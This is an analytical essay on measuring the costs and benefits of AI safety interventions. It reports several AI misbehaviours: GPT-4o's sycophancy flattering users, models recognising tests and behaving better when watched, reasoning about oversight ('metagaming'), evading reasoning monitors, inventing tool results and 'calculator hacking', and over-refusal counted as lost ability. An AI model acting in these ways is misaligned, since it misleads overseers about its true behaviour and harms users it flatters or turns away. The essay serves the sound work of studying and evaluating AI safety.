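Most researchers give each test in a suite the same weight, whatever people use the model for. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 57% of requests to OpenAI's models asked for open-ended writing, while public tests focused on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and answering questions. They also trained GPT-3 on large collections of public tasks, and people rated its answers to real requests lower than those of a version trained on human-written examples.

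The way tests are weighted can change the estimated tax a lot, even within one experiment. Xie and colleagues averaged four tests that ranged from 198 to 12,032 questions. With each test weighted equally, the short refusals lowered the average by 39 points. With each question weighted equally, the drop would be 23 points. Neither figure is more correct, since nobody chose the number of questions in each test to match what users ask.

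The Qwen experiment also has a summary score, which averages the percentage change on ten tests, four of them about safety. Ordinary safety training achieved an "average gain" of 34%, even though all six general scores fell. More than 90% of that gain came from one safety test, on which the model's score rose from 16 to 66. Such a summary can help compare training methods, but it combines the alignment tax and the safety benefit in one number.

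### Refusals that look like lost knowledge

Developers can also misread why a benchmark score fell. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and after safety training it refuses a random tenth of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score drops to 72%, although it has forgotten nothing. A developer who mistakes this drop for lost knowledge might retrain the model on facts instead of addressing the refusals.

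Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to separate the two. They asked 26 models 864 questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa and compared the answers with real surveys. When a model refused, they looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the possible answers. On 29 sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld were slightly closer to the surveys than the answers they gave (0.718 versus 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1). They call this an "alignment veto".

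OLMo-32B's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 36% over three stages of training, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67. A score that counted refusals as errors could have shown a decline.

The 0.718 and 0.690 should be compared with some caution because models refused some questions and answered others, so the two figures partly reflect different questions. When the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the gap in average accuracy also didn't hold up on the additional ones. But they could also get the models to give answers they had withheld by removing the internal signal behind refusals, which is stronger evidence that the models still had the knowledge.

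Zahraei and colleagues define "safety tax" as the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on harmless ones, which is narrower than a loss of ability. Among models with full instruction training, it averaged 11.5 points (23.9% against 12.4%). The subtraction leaves out refusals of harmless questions, which also make a model less useful. Larger models didn't have clearly higher or lower taxes. GPT-5 had a tax near zero and the highest accuracy on sensitive questions, so a model can handle these topics well without a high refusal rate.

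### Buying back the old score

Jan Leike's alternative is to measure the tax as the extra compute a safer model needs to regain its old score, which avoids some of the problems with benchmark points. He writes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch easily. He thinks a tax of 10 or even 100 times could sometimes be acceptable for AI systems that do safety research and don't have to compete for customers.

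The same loss in accuracy points can take different amounts of extra computing to recover. Suppose safety training lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 50%, and the developer has it answer some randomly chosen tasks twice. If the two attempts are independent and the developer can always recognise a correct answer, accuracy on those tasks is 75%. Answering 40% of tasks twice therefore restores the old average, so the tax is 40% extra computing. By the same method, a fall from 90% to 80% would be a tax of 62.5%, because more of the second attempts go to tasks the model already got right.

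If the developer could instead retry only after a wrong answer, the taxes would be 20% and 12.5%, so the second loss would now take less computing to repair. The result depends on both the model and how the developer uses the extra computing. It also depends on being able to recognise good answers, which is much easier for maths than for essays. More attempts won't help if the model refuses a request every time.

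Measuring the alignment tax in benchmark points or extra computing misses how much easier an aligned model can be to use. Leike notes that raw language models are hard to work with because they aren't trained to help. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and he thinks they probably would have even if the raw models had used a lot of extra computing. In the comparisons by Ouyang and colleagues, people preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The same training would look like a loss if judged only by translation and reading scores.

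### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmark scores are worth measuring only if they tell us something about what people can do with the model. For programming, there is now some direct evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs automatic tests on the code. According to The Decoder, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR reports its scores relative to that 68%.

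Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI found that the automatic tests in coding benchmarks sometimes check for one particular solution, so they can reject correct solutions that work differently.

Randomised trials with developers measure more directly whether AI helps. In the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 39%), although they had expected to save time. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

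The second trial probably understates the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. METR considers the results only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

A newer design avoids part of this problem by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task, so it can't show how well benchmark gains predict usefulness in general. It suggests that a much better model can bring a large gain in real work, even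 though earlier trials struggled to measure one.

The trials above compare AI with no AI, or a newer model with an older one. To measure an alignment tax, the most useful trial would use the same design to compare two versions of one model, one with a safety intervention and one without. The finding that half of the passing code was unacceptable doesn't justify halving a tax measured on a benchmark. If safety training made code less likely to pass the tests but easier to maintain, the benchmark would show a loss even though maintainers considered the code better.

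### When a benchmark is the right tool

Benchmarks are still the best way to find some kinds of damage. Huang and colleagues trained their model on short refusals in about ten minutes on eight processors, and a few hundred test questions were enough to show that it had lost half its accuracy. A developer could reject that version before any customer saw it. A trial with human programmers at $50 or $150 an hour would have taken much longer and cost much more to show the same thing.

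Benchmarks are easy to repeat under controlled conditions. Xie and colleagues could change the wording of the safety examples, keep the training settings the same, and see how much accuracy returned. In a live product, prices, users and competing models would all have changed in the meantime. Maths questions are also unlikely to trigger refusals, so a large drop in maths scores is good evidence that the training damaged the model's reasoning.

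A near-zero result on the same test is much weaker evidence that a safety intervention does not make the model less useful. To find out, a developer would also have to count refusals separately, compare the quality of answers to sensitive but harmless requests, and weight the results by how often users make each kind of request. Even then, the estimate would measure only how well the model answers, not whether people prefer it or keep using it.

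## Live chatbot tests that favoured a less safe model

Unlike a benchmark, an A/B test of a chatbot can measure whether people like a new model and keep using it. In April 2025 OpenAI ran one on an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users liked the new version and came back more often, so OpenAI released it. Three days later the company began to withdraw it because the model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

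### How version HH reached the public

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company measured. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the internal decisions from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes. The changes included better memory, fresher data, and adding ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

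The company used offline tests of intelligence and safety to narrow the candidate versions to a handful, then tried these on a small number of users. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

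OpenAI also runs a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model and judge how it feels. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company launched HH because the users in the test had liked it.

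The launch began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to roll back fully to the March version, GG, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that GG was also too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because reverting to an earlier version would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. Going back further would therefore have carried an alignment tax, which OpenAI chose not to accept. The tax existed only because one update contained both the flattery and the gains, and there is no obvious reason why a model must flatter people to write good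 code.

### What each test missed

OpenAI's offline test results looked good partly because none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The tests covered subjects such as maths, coding and general usefulness, while the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had also researched emotional reliance, but hadn't made this work part of its launch process.

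The live test did measure people's reactions to flattery, but counted them in the model's favour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who used the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, but they were also 10% less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising.

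These figures probably exaggerate how much a company would lose by removing flattery, because the alternative model was instructed to find people's behaviour "morally unacceptable". A company that switched to a balanced model might lose much less. But the direction of the effect is still a problem for any test that relies on approval.

OpenAI's live test was also a poor check on this update because it used some of the same feedback as the training. If training on thumbs-up ratings produces answers that please people without helping them, those answers will look like an improvement in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings.

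Even a test that recorded harm would probably have been too small to detect an increase in it. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.10% of users have a serious crisis connected with a chatbot in a given fortnight, and a new model raises this to 0.11%. In a test with 50,000 people in each group, the expected numbers of cases would be 50 and 55, a difference that chance could easily produce. To detect such a rise four times out of five, the company would need about 1.6 million people per group. The smaller test could still reliably detect a one-percentage-point change in the share of people who return the next day. Among the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week by late 2025, the same rise in crises would mean 80,000 more per fortnight.

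At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so a larger test wouldn't have found the cases either. A month before the launch, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had reported in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) that emotional use was concentrated in a small group, and warned that its effects might not be noticeable in averages across the platform.

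A longer test would have helped with only part of this. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But staff noticed the flattery before launch, and the public noticed it within two days. A longer test would matter more for harms that build up through repeated conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions, and a list of cases can't show how many would have happened anyway.

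### The apparent cost of removing flattery

Suppose a flattering model has 2% more daily users than the same model without the flattery. A team that judges models by daily return would record a 2% alignment tax for removing it, even if the extra visits helped nobody. Bing users searched more when its results were bad, and it would be the same mistake to conclude from this that better results harm a search engine.

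OpenAI has never published a figure like this for HH, and its A/B test couldn't have supplied a clean one because the candidates also differed in other ways. Some evidence suggests that training on user feedback had a large effect. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, quotes someone who worked on GPT-4o calling the increase in daily users a "wow" bump. Early versions trained heavily on this feedback had shown little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, yet did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The internal tests may have missed real improvements in everyday usefulness, so we can't attribute the whole increase to flattery.

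The estimated tax also depends on which model the company uses as its baseline. If flattery raises daily users from 100 million to 103 million and removing it brings them back to 100 million, the tax is 2.9% compared with the flattering model and zero compared with the model before it. A company that has got used to the higher number will probably see the change as a loss.

OpenAI was in a similar position after it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. The new model validated people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting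 with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

The memo is good evidence that OpenAI's managers thought the safer model was driving users away. It doesn't show how many left, since the 5% was a growth target and the memo, as reported, includes no comparison with a group that kept the old model. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in much more than tone, and a few weeks after its launch Google released an image generator that briefly took its Gemini app to the top of the app store. Daily use figures alone can't separate users who left for Google from those who left because of the colder tone.

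Perceived costs can still change what a company does. In December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. According to the report that Low reposted, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. OpenAI also said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

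When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). That is evidence against a large, lasting preference for the old model, but it is a poor measure of demand because GPT-4o was no longer the default and Altman had brought it back only for subscribers.

### Trials lasting several weeks

Outside OpenAI's product tests, several research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and followed them for weeks. In the longest of these trials to test warmth directly, the appeal of a friendlier model faded. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B,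 an open model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a relationship with the user.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They found the two equally helpful throughout. A one-day test would therefore have made the lasting drop in engagement ratings from choosing a cold version look almost three times as large as it was.

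People remained more attached to the warm versions even after most of the difference in enjoyment had gone. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a gap that grew over the month, and were more interested in seeking AI companionship. A company that counts return visits might therefore keep seeing fewer of them with a cooler model. The trial can't confirm this because it required everyone to talk to the model each weekday.

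After four weeks, the emotional and social health of people who used the warm versions was neither better nor worse than that of people who used the cold ones. Among all participants, 23% became sadder about leaving the AI while liking it less, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one. The statistical evidence for that estimate is modest, and the pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis.

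Agreement may stay appealing longer than a friendly personality does. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. People consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one. They also felt more understood by it, and that gap grew over time.

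Users of the sycophantic version also reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70 for users of the neutral version, though they spent just as much time with others. The difference is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Only one of the four main outcomes changed significantly. When seeking advice, users of the sycophantic version came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family. The researchers chose topics in which people were considering something unwise, so the effects of ordinary use are probably smaller.

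If the same pattern held for HH, running OpenAI's A/B test for three weeks would not have exposed the problem. Users would have kept rating the model highly, and OpenAI would have found the problem only by asking them about something outside the chat.

OpenAI's trial with MIT is less informative about sycophancy than its size suggests. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. Participants were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

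Heavy use might have harmed these people, or people who were already struggling might have used the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, and no group got a more or less sycophantic one, so the trial can't be used to estimate the effect of flattery. Its results are still a reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that users are doing well.

A Google DeepMind trial shows why comparison groups matter. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some models remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey, while others had neither. People's sense of closeness to the AI and their view of its usefulness changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not the model was personalised. A company that added memory for everyone could easily have credited these changes to the new feature.

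### Repeated selection for return visits

The HH test was one decision among many. If a company repeatedly tests several candidate models and releases the one that brings most people back, it selects for anything that increases return visits, whether or not it helps users. A model can bring people back by solving their problems, but also by agreeing with them, ending each answer with another suggestion, or keeping them from trying a competitor by guessing when it should say it doesn't know.

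Small gains from flattery can add up over several releases. Suppose each candidate changes daily return partly through usefulness and partly through flattery, and that these effects vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Choosing the candidate with the highest daily return out of five then adds, on average, about 0.4 points through usefulness and 0.4 through flattery. After five releases, flattery has added about 2 points to daily return, although nobody tried to increase it. If usefulness is harder to improve and varies only half as much, each release adds about 0.5 points through flattery and 0.1 through usefulness.

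*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta repeatedly improved its social chat models and compared them in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of eight new models increased both the breadth and the depth of engagement, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Meta also assessed safety and how well the models kept to their assigned characters. But a seven-day engagement test can't show whether engagement rose because the conversation was better or because the models had a stronger pull on lonely users.

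Selection through A/B tests has a weak effect on a model's behaviour compared with training. Choosing one of five models gives the company very little information about how to change that behaviour, while training on user feedback can draw on millions of ratings. GPT-4o's training probably produced most of its flattery, and the A/B test failed to stop it. Other checks can also counteract selection if managers let them override A/B results. After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

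The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, writes that OpenAI reportedly prioritised engagement metrics when tuning its finished models, to get people to log in daily. If so, a later A/B test that measured daily return would favour the same behaviour the tuning was meant to produce.

### What a return visit shows

OpenAI's defence of return visits as a measure is reasonable. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do, that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. On this view, daily return is a better measure than hours of use, since someone who gets a quick answer can leave and still come back tomorrow. People can also switch chatbots without leaving their friends behind, so they are freer to leave than the users of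 a social network.

Some adults want a warm chatbot, too. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. In the longer trials, neither warmth nor sycophancy reduced average emotional well-being. A company that removes a style people enjoy, without evidence that it harms them, leaves them worse off for little gain.

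This is a better argument for warmth than for sycophancy, since a model can be kind and still criticise a foolish plan. People who chose the sycophantic model weren't significantly more likely to say it gave the most useful advice, and they had talked to each model for only three turns. People can also become attached to a model, which can make switching harder than it looks.

A company could settle the disagreement by randomly assigning each person one of two versions of a model that differ only in how readily they agree with users, then following both groups for months. It would need to count visits and also find out later whether people had solved the problems they brought, because people give higher ratings on the spot to answers that agree with them.

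| Result for people with the less sycophantic version | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They return less often and solve fewer problems | Return visits reflected usefulness, so the change has a real cost to users |
| They return less often but solve as many problems | The company loses visits that users may have enjoyed but didn't need |
| They return less often at first but as often later | A short test overstated the cost |

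The company would have to examine rare harms separately, since any of these averages could hide them. After several weeks, it could also tell people which version they had used, let them try the other, and ask which they wanted to keep. If most informed adults still chose the more agreeable version and were no worse off, critics would have a weaker case for removing it.

Another useful measure is whether people keep using a chatbot after a trial ends, since participants may chat during the trial only because they agreed to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks of either word games or Replika, a companion chatbot, then checked four weeks later how much each group had continued with its activity.

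OpenAI may already have some of the relevant data. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed its records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records can't show how HH would have affected retention over a year, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days.

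## How well pre-release safety tests predict harm in use

The benefit of a safety intervention is the harm it prevents. Before release, developers mostly estimate this from how often a model fails on a set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes one such set. OpenAI built it from real conversations that its existing models weren't yet handling well, and counts an answer as a failure if it breaks the company's safety policies.

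If an old model fails on 20% of the difficult prompts in a safety test and a new one fails on 5%, harm in use may fall by much less than three quarters. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 real requests are as difficult as the test prompts, and the old model also gives harmful answers to about 3 of the ordinary ones. It then fails on 2 difficult requests and 3 ordinary ones. The new model fails on 0.5 difficult requests and the same 3 ordinary ones, so total failures fall from 5 to 3.5, or by 30%. If the new training also raised ordinary failures from 3 to 5, the total would rise to 5.5, but the test would still show a large improvement.

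Choosing prompts because an old model failed on them also favours the new model. In an extreme case, two models are equally safe, and each fails on its own random 10% of borderline prompts. On a test made of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time. Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is smaller in practice, but OpenAI acknowledges it for another of its tests, a fixed set of attacks. OpenAI expects earlier models to do badly on that test because the attacks were designed to defeat them.

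Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared results on OpenAI's hard prompts with what happened in ChatGPT. An AI grader counted harmful replies in real conversations before and after each release. These five of their 27 comparisons show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Type of harmful reply | Releases | Failures on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
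|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 7.7% to 0% | 13.2 to 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 8.7% to 0.9% | 9.4 to 7.2 |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Help with violent crime | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

Results on the hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 16 of all 27 cases. Even the rates in use count bad replies rather than the harm that results from them. Someone who gets a harmful answer may ignore it, or could have found the same information with a search engine.

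One safety test also can't replace another. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through three tests of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of the 18 on the test of carrying out harmful tasks but second worst at resisting instructions hidden in the material it read. The harmful-task test scores how much of a task a model completes, so a model too weak to finish can look safe.

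### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested, in which case its test results will understate how often it misbehaves in use. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested.

Suppose a model would fail on 10% of a test's prompts if they came up in real use, but it recognises 80% of them as tests and answers those perfectly. It then fails on 10% of the remaining 20%, or 2% of the test. If its successor would fail just as often in real use but recognises 95% of the prompts, the test failure rate drops to 0.5%. The developer would record a 75% reduction in failures, although the change prevented no harm.

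Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. But recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. In a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of cases, mostly in a single test about sabotaging safety evaluations. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

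The researchers also looked for any reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the task, which OpenAI calls metagaming. It appeared in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the cheating tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. The AI monitor judged that this reasoning often influenced what the model did in the tests.

OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. According to the summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are becoming more misleading. That is plausible, but more signs of awareness don't show how much the model's behaviour changed. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitors of its reasoning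 in some tests, so counts of visible awareness may become less reliable.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that addresses both problems, called deployment simulation. It replays real past conversations with a new model before release to estimate how often the model will misbehave in use. There are five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. In each, pick a message from the user, keep everything up to that point, and delete the rest.
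2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader and use it to count each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with that misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

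Suppose the sample has 200,000 conversations and the grader finds 20 replies that encourage hatred. The forecast is then about 10 per 100,000. The researchers don't have to guess how common difficult requests are, because the sample already contains them in their usual proportions. They add half a case to each count so that a count of zero doesn't produce a forecast of zero.

GPT-5.2 also classified only 5.1% of the replayed real conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for ordinary use.

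OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 (August 2025) through GPT-5.4 (March 2026). The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including harmful content and various forms of dishonesty. The sample covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people save their most sensitive requests for temporary chats, the true rates of misbehaviour could be higher.

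### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation directly with the hard prompts for nine kinds of harmful content. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7.

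The simulation had no advantage for smaller changes. In those 14 cases, it was right 8 times and the hard prompts were right 9 times, about what chance would produce. A developer doesn't know before release which changes will turn out to be large, so the simulation's 12 out of 13 on large changes overstates how much the developer can trust any particular forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often rare misbehaviour would occur after release were off by a median factor of 1.5. Rates often don't change much between releases, so a developer could instead assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

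The average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. For lying about tools, such as inventing the result of a search, the simulation forecast 198 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 207. The previous model's rate was only 65, so assuming no change would have missed a threefold increase. For stating facts that the model's reasoning indicated were untrue, the simulation forecast 127 and the real rate was 322. The previous model's rate of 268 was much closer. Without this one behaviour, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than assuming no change.

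The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The previous model's rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 with the new model, but it rose to 35.2, which was 21 times the forecast.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. A perfectly realistic simulation would have produced the same rates as real use. The rates often differed, so much of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. New forecasts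 will have to show whether the fix worked.

The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so the second set was still a fair blind test. Neither set showed a clear advantage over the previous release's rates. The forecasts for earlier releases were all retrospective.

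Even so, the simulation can find problems that nobody has written a test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automatic search would have found it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so this one success doesn't show how often the search would miss a new problem.

### Public chats and coding agents

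Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply to these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned replies with the models' actual rates in ChatGPT.

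In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years out of date. Forecasts from recent private data were off by a factor of 1.8. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were much less accurate for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, since few of the old chats involved either. Both authors also worked on the original method at OpenAI, so a replication by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

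Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke serious misconduct, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Ordinary chats may therefore give some indication of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Sheahan and Carroll suggest, Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failures, such as making things up, in which case a good score is weaker evidence about serious failures.

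Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this in a test could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses. When the second model had access to the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool use, an AI judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence of a benefit than a score on hard prompts, at least for that kind of work.

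### What a single reply leaves out

Click logs do not record how users would have reacted to stories they were not shown. Deployment simulation avoids this problem because a grader can judge whether a new reply is harmful without knowing how the user would react. Like Amazon's replayed searches, it is informative because it uses typical requests and measures the same thing as the later check.

In the simulation, the new model writes one reply to a conversation that the old model shaped, and the user's next message is still missing. Suppose the old model gradually encourages someone's delusion over 20 messages, and the new one would have questioned it at the start. If the simulation tests the new model only on message 20, when the person is already convinced, it would understate the benefit, because the conversation might never have got that far with the new model.

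Pre-release tests can also underestimate harm. A warmer model might give replies that are each harmless while people slowly come to depend on it. For replies that encourage emotional reliance, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 32.1. Slow changes in how people used the model might explain part of this gap, but so could problems with the tests' realism.

Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in OpenAI's early experiments. That is some evidence that later turns matter little for the behaviours OpenAI tracks, but a simulated user can't show how a real person changes over months of using a new model. The real-world check for GPT-5.4 couldn't show this either, because it covered only the second and third weeks after release.

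Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from changes in what people asked, and some may have come from OpenAI's updates between releases. A forecast based on last month's conversations could therefore be accurate at launch and badly wrong six months later.

### How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

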